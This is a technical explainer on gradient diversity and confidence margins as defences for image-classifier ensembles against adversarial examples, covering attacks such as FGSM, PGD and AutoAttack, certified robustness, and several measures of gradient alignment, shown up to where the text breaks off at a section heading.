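# Gradient diversity and confidence margins as defences for classifier ensembles

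## Classifier ensembles and the attacks they face

A classifier ensemble is a group of classifiers, called members, that all receive the same input, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one answer. Engineers first built ensembles to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, since the combined answer can still be right when some members are wrong. In the late 2010s researchers also began trying them as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. One version of this defence trains the members so that no single alteration works well against all of them and each member scores the right answer above the others by a wide margin.

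A small classifier might sort colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, including cat, dog and deer, as in the standard research benchmark CIFAR-10. Its input is a list of 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue values of every pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output is a confidence vector of ten non-negative numbers that add up to 1, one for each class. For a photograph of a cat, the classifier might assign 0.45 to cat, 0.40 to dog and the rest to other classes. It predicts "cat" because that number is the largest. The confidence margin is the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class, which is 0.05 here. The margin is negative when the classifier is wrong.

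Attackers and defenders both need the input gradient of the classifier's loss. Training reduces this loss, which is large when the classifier has little confidence in the correct class. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that confidence, which is 0.80 for the cat. For each of the 3,072 input values, the input gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Together, these rates point in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, also computes this gradient efficiently.

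### Three ways to combine members

Suppose that three such classifiers look at the same cat. The figures are invented, and contrived so that the choice of rule matters:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer | Other seven classes | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Member B | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Member C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
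| Average | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.07 | |

Majority vote counts only each member's top class, so cat wins by two to one. Averaging adds up the members' confidences for each class, and dog wins even though no member ranks it first. The max-margin rule adopts the answer of the member with the widest gap between its top two classes, so the ensemble calls the cat a deer. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines both the max-margin rule and averaging, which it treats as the equal-weight case of a weighted sum. The confidence margin depends on the correct class, which is unknown at test time, so the max-margin rule compares the top class with the runner-up instead. As a result, a member that is confidently wrong can decide the result alone.

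### The perturbation budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a distance ε of an image it gets right. This distance ε is the perturbation budget, and its value means little without a stated way of measuring distance.

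The L-infinity norm measures a change by its largest single entry. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on the 0-to-1 scale one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of ε = 8/255, the most common for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. A budget of ε = 0.01 allows about two and a half steps. Some papers keep the 0-to-255 scale and write 8/255 as ε = 8.

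The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Moving all 3,072 values of the small photograph by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

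Attack budgets are small because the perturbation must not change the correct answer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an L-infinity budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. Real attackers do not have to stay within such budgets. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but they defend testing against them because a classifier that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

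### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters and $J$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every input value moves by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down if not.

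Each of these changes has almost no effect by itself, but the attack works because there are so many of them and they all raise the loss. Suppose that every derivative for the cat photograph has a size of 0.01. With ε = 8/255, the loss then rises by about 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 = 0.96, from 0.80 to 1.76, which cuts the confidence in "cat" from 0.45 to 0.17. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the loss by about 0.02. In tests by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut an undefended network's accuracy on test images from 99.2% to 6.4%.

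FGSM relies on a gradient measured at the original image for the whole length of the step, and the gradient may turn along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, measures it again as it goes. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats a short step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget if a step leaves it, which for L-infinity means clipping each value. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. After the last step, the attacker can restart from another random point and keep the best result.

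PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn that FGSM should never be the only test of a defence.

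An attacker treats the whole ensemble as one classifier and differentiates its combined output. This is straightforward when the ensemble averages its members' outputs, but harder when it counts their votes. A tiny change to the image almost never alters the vote count, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way around such components, which is to run the real component forwards and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a vote count, the members' average confidence is an obvious approximation to use.

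An attacker using PGD still has to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without a random component. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it does not adapt to the defence being tested.

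### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the ensemble, including its parameters. A transfer attacker, who lacks this knowledge, trains a substitute model, often on the same data, makes adversarial examples against it, and applies them to the unseen target. This works because of transferability, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines as the ability of adversarial examples made for one model to mislead others with different architectures and training data.

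The strength of a transfer attack depends on the substitute model. Seven-step PGD using the network's own gradients reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% on examples from a separately trained copy hardened in the same way. On examples from a copy trained only on ordinary images, it was 86.0%, barely below the network's accuracy on clean images. Transfer attacks are therefore an easier test, and a defence's results against them are weak evidence of how it would perform against a white-box attacker.

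An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must come after the defenders have completely specified the defence, and that if they change it, the attacker can respond. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. An attacker who knows every parameter but runs PGD on its default settings may still miss gradient masking, a defect in which gradients stop guiding the attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Attempts to adapt can also fall short. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, including a diverse ensemble, although the designers of nearly all of them had done some adaptive evaluation.

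### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after a given attack. When the attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy, so it is an upper bound on the true robustness.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The classifier returns each answer with a radius and a proof that no change to the input within that radius alters the answer. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines certified accuracy at a radius δ as the probability that the answer is correct and its guaranteed radius is at least δ. No future attack within δ can push accuracy on the certified images below that figure, but other images need their own proofs.

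Yang and colleagues certify their ensembles with a method called randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent class. If that class comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer cannot change within the L2 radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

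where σ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, and with 90% of the noisy copies coming out as cat and 10% as dog, the radius is 0.64. Since one can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, the certificate itself holds with a high probability that the user chooses in advance.

Such guarantees reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of full-sized photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, and the noise needed for the largest radius cut ordinary accuracy to 44%. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up against attacks but scales poorly to large models, and certified radii are still typically smaller than changes nobody would notice.

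### One perturbation for several members

Every member of an ensemble receives the same altered image, so a single perturbation has to mislead enough of them at once. In a majority vote of three, it has to mislead two. Under averaging, a member that remains confidently correct can outweigh one that is wrong. The max-margin rule offers less protection of this kind, because one member that favours the wrong class by a wide enough margin determines the ensemble's prediction.

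An ordinary ensemble adds little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, and attacked them using FGSM with ε = 0.25. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to fool all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed to fool just one. They attribute this to networks learning similar functions when trained on the same task, so a perturbation in a direction that harms one tends to harm the rest. Averaging also raises certified accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1.5, Yang and colleagues measured 21.9% for a single smoothed model and 24.2% for a plain average of three.

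The members tend to be vulnerable to the same changes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) describe each member as having its own set of harmful directions, so an attacker can use only those where enough of the sets overlap. They proposed shrinking the overlap by training the members' input gradients to point in different directions, so that a step that raises one member's loss has little effect on another's, or even lowers it. They designed the method for transfer attacks and tested it against them. Wide confidence margins also make each member harder to fool. If two members have equally steep gradients, an attacker has to push about ten times as far to overcome a margin of 0.5 as to overcome the cat's margin of 0.05.

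## Why misaligned gradients and wide margins limit an attacker

Gradient diversity and confidence margins both appear in one formula for how far an attacker must move an image to change an averaging ensemble's answer. The derivation starts with one wrong class and each member's margin $m_j(x)$, which is member $j$'s confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in that wrong class. If member $j$ has weight $w_j$, the ensemble ranks the correct class above the wrong one when the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j m_j(x)$ is positive. Plain averaging gives every member the same weight, which is 1 in the examples below.

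Write $g_j$ for the gradient of $m_j$ at the original image $x_0$. A small change $\delta$ moves member $j$'s margin by about the dot product $g_j \cdot \delta$, so the sum becomes

$$\sum_j w_j m_j(x_0+\delta) \approx \sum_j w_j m_j(x_0) + \delta \cdot \sum_j w_j g_j$$

Only the summed gradient matters here. An attacker with an L2 budget does best to step directly against it, and a step of length $r$ lowers the sum of margins by $r$ times the length of the summed gradient. The sum reaches zero at what one can call the linear radius:

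$$r_{\text{lin}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j(x_0)}{\left\|\sum_j w_j g_j\right\|_2}$$

Wider margins raise the numerator. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when added, which lowers the denominator.

Suppose that two members each give cat a confidence of 0.8 and dog 0.2, with no other classes, so that both margins are 0.6. Suppose also that both gradients have length 1. The length of their sum depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel gradients, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones:

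$$\|g_1+g_2\|_2 = \sqrt{2+2\cos\theta}$$

At cosine 1 the sum has length 2 and the linear radius is 1.2/2 = 0.60, the same distance the attacker would need against either member alone. At cosine 0 the radius is 0.85, because the best step runs diagonally between the two harmful directions and each unit of length lowers each margin by only 0.71. At cosine −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees, the radius is 1.20. If the gradients were exactly opposite, every small step that lowered one member's margin would raise the other's by the same amount, and the linear estimate of the radius would be unbounded.

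That last case is a reason to be cautious about the approximation. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which proposes a rating for gradient diversity, states the underlying assumption explicitly: a member's confidence in the correct class falls if and only if the perturbation points against that member's gradient. The assumption need hold only for most inputs and reasonable perturbations, but neural networks are nonlinear, and an attacker using PGD recomputes the gradient after every step to exploit this.

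### Theorem 1

Yang and colleagues replace the approximation with a bound on how much the members can bend. They call a member β-smooth if the gradient of each of its confidences changes by at most β for every unit of L2 distance. A linear model has β = 0. A margin is the difference between two confidences, so its gradient can change by up to 2β per unit, and over a distance $r$ the linear estimate of one margin can be wrong by at most ½ × 2β × $r^2$ = β$r^2$. Their Theorem 1 adds up these errors over the members and divides by $r$. For an ensemble that classifies $x_0$ correctly, no perturbation shorter than $r$ changes the answer if, for every wrong class,

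$$\left\|\sum_j w_j g_j\right\|_2 \le \frac{1}{r}\sum_j w_j m_j(x_0) - \beta r \sum_j w_j$$

This is the sufficient condition, which assumes that all the bending helps the attacker. The necessary condition assumes that it all helps the defender. If the ensemble is robust at radius $r$, then for every wrong class

$$\left\|\sum_j w_j g_j\right\|_2 \le \frac{1}{r}\sum_j w_j m_j(x_0) + \beta r \sum_j w_j$$

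For the two members above, with β = 0.1, solving each condition for $r$ gives these radii:

| Cosine | Length of summed gradient | Robust up to | Linear radius | Not robust beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

At cosine 0, then, the theorem guarantees robustness up to a radius of about 0.77, excludes it beyond about 0.99, and is inconclusive in between. (The necessary inequality holds again above about 6.1, but an ensemble that isn't robust at one radius isn't robust at any larger one.) Diversity raises both limits but also widens the gap between them, from 0.07 at cosine 1 to 1.00 at cosine −0.5. The more the gradients cancel, the more the outcome depends on curvature, which the theorem bounds only in the worst case.

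A β of 0.1 is optimistic. In this example, at cosine 0, the necessary condition no longer rules out any radius once β exceeds about 0.21, and the guaranteed radius falls to 0.07 at β = 100. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary neural networks are nonsmooth or have only coarse bounds on β, so applying the theorem to them directly would certify almost nothing. They therefore smooth the members by averaging their confidences over Gaussian noise of strength σ, which reduces β to at most 2/σ². With σ = 0.5, this bound gives a β of 8, at which the guaranteed radius in the example is 0.23. Reducing β to 0.1 by this bound would take noise of strength 4.5 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would make the images unrecognisable. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter than as a practical certificate, and the certificates that Yang and colleagues report come from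 randomized smoothing of the whole ensemble.

Yang and colleagues prove almost the same pair of conditions for the max-margin rule, but only for two members. With two members, the rule reduces to a sum. If one is right by 0.3 and the other is wrong by 0.2, the rule follows the member with the wider margin and the ensemble is right, which matches the positive sum of 0.1. But the attacker can push the two members towards different wrong classes, so the inequality has to hold for every pair of wrong classes, one for each member. With ten classes, that makes 81 checks, compared with nine under averaging. The necessary condition also assumes that the correct class stays among each member's top two throughout the attack budget. With three or more members, the rule compares the most confident correct member with the most confident wrong one. Taking this maximum breaks the Taylor expansion that the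 proof depends on. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the same tendency holds and leave the proof to future work.

### When an ensemble beats its members

The paper's abstract also claims that an ensemble can always achieve higher certified robustness than a single member "under mild conditions". For two members that are both robust at radius $r$, the claim takes the form of a lower bound $R$ on the ensemble's radius:

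$$R = r \cdot \frac{1-\Delta}{1+\Delta} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - C(1-\cos\theta)}}$$

Here $\cos\theta$ is an upper limit on the cosine between the members' gradients. $\Delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how large the curvature is relative to the members' margins. $C$ is at most ½, which it reaches when the members' weighted margins are equal. With no curvature, equal margins and perpendicular gradients, $R$ is 1.41 times $r$, which matches the increase from 0.60 to 0.85 in the example.

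The conditions become stricter as $\Delta$ grows. With equal margins, the bound exceeds $r$ at $\Delta$ = 0.1 only if the cosine is below about 0.34. At $\Delta$ = 0.2 the cosine must be below about −0.11, so perpendicular gradients would not be enough. An average of the two members cannot do worse than $r$, because both rank the correct class first everywhere within that distance. But proving an improvement with this bound requires very smooth members or gradients that point in very different directions.

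Unequal margins also weaken the effect. If one member has a margin of 0.9 and the other 0.1, $C$ falls to 0.18 under equal weights, and perpendicular gradients add about 10% to the radius instead of the 41% they add when the margins are equal. The wide-margin member's gradient makes up most of the sum, and the other gradient is too short to cancel much of it. When there are only two classes, weighting each member in proportion to the other's margin restores $C$ to ½.

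### More than two members

For $N$ members with equal margins $m$, gradients of length 1 and the same cosine $c$ between every pair, the linear radius under plain averaging is

$$r_{\text{lin}} = m\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}}$$

When the members' gradients are perpendicular, the linear radius grows with the square root of the number of members, $N$. With margins of 0.6, it is 1.04 for three members and 1.90 for ten. Even slight alignment limits the radius to $m/\sqrt{c}$, where $m$ is the margin and $c$ is the cosine between each pair of gradients. At a cosine of 0.5, the limit is 0.85 however many members there are, and two members with perpendicular gradients already reach that. At a cosine of 0.25, the limit is 1.20, and ten members reach 1.05.

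The gradients of a large ensemble's members cannot all strongly oppose one another. The squared length of the summed gradient is $N + N(N-1)c$, which cannot be negative, so the cosine $c$ cannot fall below $-1/(N-1)$. Two gradients can be exactly opposite, but the lowest cosine that every pair can share is −0.5 for three gradients and −0.1 for eleven. Perpendicular gradients are therefore close to the best a large ensemble can achieve.

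When $c$ is at its lower limit, the gradients cancel completely and the linear radius becomes infinite. The sufficient condition then reduces to $r \le \sqrt{m/\beta}$, regardless of the number of members. For margins of 0.6 and β = 0.1, this bound is 2.45. Because the length of the summed gradient cannot be negative, no arrangement of gradients can increase the theorem's guarantee further. A larger guarantee requires wider margins or smoother members.

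Yang and colleagues also prove that if two separate weighted ensembles both satisfy the sufficient condition at $r$, merging them gives a larger ensemble that is robust at some radius strictly greater than $r$, unless their summed gradients lie along the same line. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which implies that the sum of two vectors at an angle is shorter than their lengths added together. The proof doesn't guarantee a minimum increase in radius, and the increase is negligible when the gradients are nearly parallel.

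### How far "sufficient and necessary" holds

According to the abstract, Theorem 1 shows that "diversified gradient and large confidence margin are sufficient and necessary conditions" for certified robustness when the members are smooth. This overstates the theorem, because its sufficient and necessary conditions are different inequalities. They differ by 2βr after dividing by the total weight, and coincide only when the members are linear (β = 0).

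Gradient diversity enters both inequalities only through the length of the summed gradient, which short gradients keep down just as well as diverse ones do. For example, two members with margins of 0.6 and parallel gradients of length 0.5 have no gradient diversity, yet their linear radius is 1.20, the same as for two members with the same margins, gradients of length 1 and a cosine of −0.5. Yang and colleagues mention this route but set it aside, arguing that simply shrinking the gradients would limit what the members can learn. That may be a good reason to train for diversity, but it does not make diversity necessary.

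A margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the model's scores, so a wide margin is not necessary in itself. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019), which chooses members' weights to raise a certified bound on the margin, notes that multiplying a model's output by a constant multiplies its margin but does not change its robustness. In Theorem 1, the margins, the gradients and β all grow by the same factor, so the result does not change. The paper therefore normalises each model's margin before comparing or combining them.

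Confidences that must add up to 1 cannot be scaled in quite this way, but the raw scores behind them can. A network usually computes the confidences by exponentiating one raw score per class and dividing each result by their sum. If a member gives cat 0.8 and dog 0.2, doubling its raw scores raises its margin from 0.6 to 0.88 but leaves the boundary between cat and dog where it was, so the attacker has to go no further than before. Yet if the raw scores are linear in the image, the linear radius more than doubles, because the confidence curve flattens as it approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks. The linear estimate leaves out the curve's bend between the image and the boundary, and only β accounts for it.

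The inequalities must also hold for every wrong class, including ones the ensemble barely considers. Yang and colleagues combine the gradient and margin terms into the ensemble robustness indicator, which has a separate value for each wrong class $y$:

$$I_y = \frac{\left\|\sum_j w_j g_j\right\|_2 - \frac{1}{r}\sum_j w_j m_j(x_0)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The margins and gradients on the right are measured against $y$. Smaller values are better for the defender. The ensemble is certainly robust at $r$ if the largest value is at most −βr, and certainly not robust if it is above βr.

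A preprint version of the paper takes the smallest value at this step, which contradicts the theorem as stated in the paper. The largest value is needed because misaligning the gradients against one wrong class does not protect the ensemble against another. Suppose two members each give cat 0.55, dog 0.35 and deer 0.10, and their summed gradient has length 1.41 against either wrong class. At $r$ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the indicator is −0.19 for deer and 0.31 for dog. The smallest value is well below −0.05 and would seem to certify the ensemble. The largest is well above 0.05, which is correct because, on the linear estimate, an attacker needs to move the image only 0.28 to change the prediction from cat to dog.

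### The choice of norm

The cosine is a natural measure of diversity only because Theorem 1 concerns L2 perturbations. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker's best step moves every input value by ε, against the sign of the corresponding entry in the summed gradient. The sum of margins therefore falls by ε times the L1 norm of the summed gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

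In a two-pixel example, two members each have a margin of 0.6. If both gradients are (1, 0), the linear radius against an L2 attacker is 0.60. Perpendicular gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) raise it to 0.85. Against an L-infinity attacker the radius is 0.60 in both cases, because the summed gradients, (2, 0) and (1, 1), both have an L1 norm of 2. Diversity therefore brings no first-order gain against this attacker. The L-infinity attacker can change both pixels by the full amount, whereas the L2 attacker must divide a fixed length between them.

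The same can happen with real images. If one member looked only at the top half of a photograph and the other only at the bottom half, their gradients would be perpendicular at every image, but an L-infinity attacker could still perturb both halves.

An ensemble gains robustness against this attacker when its members' gradients have opposite signs for the same input value. Gradients of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are also perpendicular and have length 1, but their entries for the second pixel cancel. The L-infinity linear radius for the pair is 0.85, double the 0.42 for two identical copies of either gradient. A cosine of 0 can therefore occur with no gain or with a doubled radius. For gradients that spread over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image like independent Gaussian noise, the gain would be close to the 41% of the L2 case. The two-pixel example with no gain is therefore a worst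 case, and the gain for trained members could be above or below 41%, depending on how far they rely on the same pixels.

*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* accounts for the attacker's norm from the start. It bounds each member by a linear function and looks for weights that make noisy coefficients cancel across members, so that the combined coefficients have a smaller q-norm, where q depends on the attacker (q = 1 for L-infinity, q = 2 for L2). Yang and colleagues also say that their analysis extends to other norms. But the most common CIFAR-10 attack budget is L-infinity, so a defence that trains for low cosines and then faces that budget relies on a relation that the L2 theorem does not establish.

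### Independent members and the attacker who breaks independence

A different argument for diverse ensembles leaves gradients out and counts failures. If members fail independently, a majority of them will rarely fail on the same image. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, work this out for members taken from a Rashomon set, the collection of models whose training objective comes within a small tolerance of the best one. They consider a majority vote of $k$ members, with $k$ odd, and some fixed way of perturbing each image. If each member fails on a perturbed image with probability at most $p$, where $p$ is below ½, and the failures are independent, then

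$$\Pr(\text{majority fails}) \le \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

With $p$ = 0.2, the bound on the failure rate of an eleven-member ensemble is 8.6%, and an exact calculation gives 1.2%. The failure rate falls exponentially as the number of members increases.

Independence does nearly all the work. Hsu and colleagues also prove a version for correlated members, in which no pair of failures has a correlation above ρ. As $k$ grows, that bound does not go to zero but levels off at

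$$\frac{p(1-p)\rho}{p(1-p)\rho + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}$$

With $p$ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, this upper bound is 15%. At a correlation of about 0.14 it reaches 20%, the same as a single member's failure rate, even with infinitely many voters. An actual ensemble may do better, but correlations of that size arise easily. Some photographs are dark, cropped or ambiguous and lie near the boundary for every member, so failures on them would coincide even without an attack.

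An attacker makes things worse, because the probabilities in both theorems refer to one given way of perturbing images. The theorems stay true for a white-box attack, but their assumptions have to hold for the perturbations it produces, and the attack is designed to find perturbations on which the members fail together. If each of eleven members fails on a random perturbation with probability 0.2, independently across members and perturbations, a single random perturbation fools a majority 1.2% of the time. An attacker who can query the ensemble and tries 200 random perturbations finds one that works about 90% of the time, and following the gradient is a far more efficient search.

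The two linear members with perpendicular gradients illustrate this geometrically. For linear models, Hsu and colleagues prove that an attack aimed at one model lowers another's margin in proportion to the cosine between their weights, so at cosine 0 the other's margin doesn't change. To overturn the average by attacking only the first member, the attacker has to drive that member's margin from 0.6 down to −0.6, which takes a step of 1.20, whereas a diagonal step against both members takes 0.85. Testing this ensemble only with examples made against one member would therefore overstate its radius by 41%, and the two members' failures would appear unrelated in the same test.

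Most of Hsu and colleagues' experiments on diversity are of this single-target kind. On six tabular datasets, they attacked the best decision tree in the Rashomon set and tested the other trees on the resulting examples. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's were more robust, with rank correlations above 0.7 on four of the datasets. These results support what they call reactive robustness, in which an institution that detects an attack on one model switches to another. They are much weaker evidence about ensembles in which the attacker targets every member at once.

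They do consider an attacker who targets several models together, but doubt that this is practical, for two reasons. The first is that attacking many diverse models at once takes a lot of computation. This is plausible for decision trees, which have no gradients to follow, and they report an experiment with trees in which switching still worked under multi-model attacks. The argument is weak for neural networks, where the gradient of an average of ten members takes about as much computation as ten ordinary gradients. The second and more important reason is that a perturbation that fools many diverse models may not exist. Independence cannot settle whether one exists, because that depends on the best perturbation within the budget, not a typical one. Theorem 1 does address this question, within the limits set by β.

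*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) extends single-model verification methods to cover all members of an ensemble jointly. The resulting guarantees are substantially stronger than those from verifying the members one at a time. According to the paper, an ensemble's apparent effectiveness may be misleading unless someone certifies its joint robustness or ensures that its members are vulnerable in different regions. The paper's methods could not scale beyond tiny models.

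## How gradient alignment and confidence margins are measured

Joint verification did not scale to ordinary networks, so researchers instead measure how closely the members' input gradients align and how wide their margins are, which takes little computation. Both quantities have several definitions, and the choice of definition can change which of two ensembles appears safer.

### Six measures of alignment

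For members $i$ and $j$ with input gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, the pairwise cosine is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2\,\|g_j\|_2}$$

Three members have three such cosines and five members have ten. The simplest way to combine them into a single number is to take the mean. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a training method for diverse ensembles, first takes the absolute value of each cosine, which is lowest when two gradients are perpendicular. The plain cosine is lowest when they are exactly opposite, and *TRS* regards such members as contradictory rather than diverse.

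Kariyappa and Qureshi use coherence, the largest cosine among all pairs. Because a maximum is awkward to minimise in training, they replace it with a smooth LogSumExp approximation, the gradient alignment loss:

$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{i<j} \exp(c_{ij})$$

Theorem 1 instead uses the norm of the weighted sum of the gradients, $\|\sum_j w_j g_j\|_2$, which depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions.

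*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* counts directions instead. Its gradient diversity rating is the share of all directions $v$ in which a small step lowers every member's confidence in the correct class, averaged over the test images. For a single image with two members whose gradients are at an angle θ, or three members with pairwise angles $\theta_{12}$, $\theta_{13}$ and $\theta_{23}$, the share is

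$$R_2 = \frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}, \qquad R_3 = \frac{2\pi-\theta_{12}-\theta_{13}-\theta_{23}}{4\pi}$$

There is no convenient formula for five or more members, so the paper suggests sampling random directions. Identical members score 0.5, and $N$ members with perpendicular gradients score $1/2^N$.

In an example ensemble, labelled "mixed", the three members have gradients (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Their pairwise cosines are 0.6, −0.6 and −0.36. The table compares this ensemble with three others: one with perpendicular gradients of length 1, one with two gradients of (1, 0, 0) opposed by one of (−1, 0, 0), and one with three short, parallel gradients of (0.3, 0, 0). Lower values are better for the defender in every row.

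| | Mixed | Perpendicular | Opposed | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | −0.12 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Mean absolute cosine | 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GAL | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 2.10 |
| Norm of the sum | 1.51 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gradient diversity rating | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |

The mixed ensemble beats the perpendicular one on three measures and loses on the other three. GAL and the norm of the sum rank the four ensembles in exactly opposite orders.

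The correct ranking depends on how the ensemble combines its members. Suppose every member is linear and has a margin of 0.6 over the only wrong class that matters. Under averaging, the attacker must move the image 1.04 to fool the perpendicular ensemble, 1.19 for the mixed, 1.80 for the opposed and 2.00 for the short, which matches the ranking by norm. Under majority voting, the attacker needs to fool only two members and picks the pair whose gradients are most closely aligned. The distances are then 0.60 for the opposed ensemble, 0.67 for the mixed and 0.85 for the perpendicular, which matches the ranking by coherence. The short ensemble still requires 2.00, but cosine-based measures cannot reflect this because a cosine ignores gradient length.

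The opposed ensemble gets a perfect diversity rating because no direction harms all three members, but a step of 0.60 still overturns its majority vote. The rating also measures how common harmful directions are, even though an attacker needs only one. Going from three perpendicular members to ten cuts the rating by a factor of 128 but raises the linear radius under averaging only from 1.04 to 1.90.

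*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* warns against reading the rating on its own. Three ordinary networks should score about 1/8, and three copies of one adversarially trained network should score 0.5, which is worse, yet the copies may well be harder to fool. A useless ensemble whose members each return one fixed class for every image has zero gradients and a perfect rating.

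GAL approximates coherence poorly because LogSumExp is close to the maximum only when the largest entry is much larger than the rest, and cosines cannot exceed 1. Five members with perpendicular gradients have a GAL of 2.30. If two of the gradients become identical, coherence jumps from 0 to 1, but GAL rises only to 2.46, out of a maximum of 3.30. In practice, GAL behaves more like an average of the cosines with a mild penalty for spread.

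### Which gradient, and at which image

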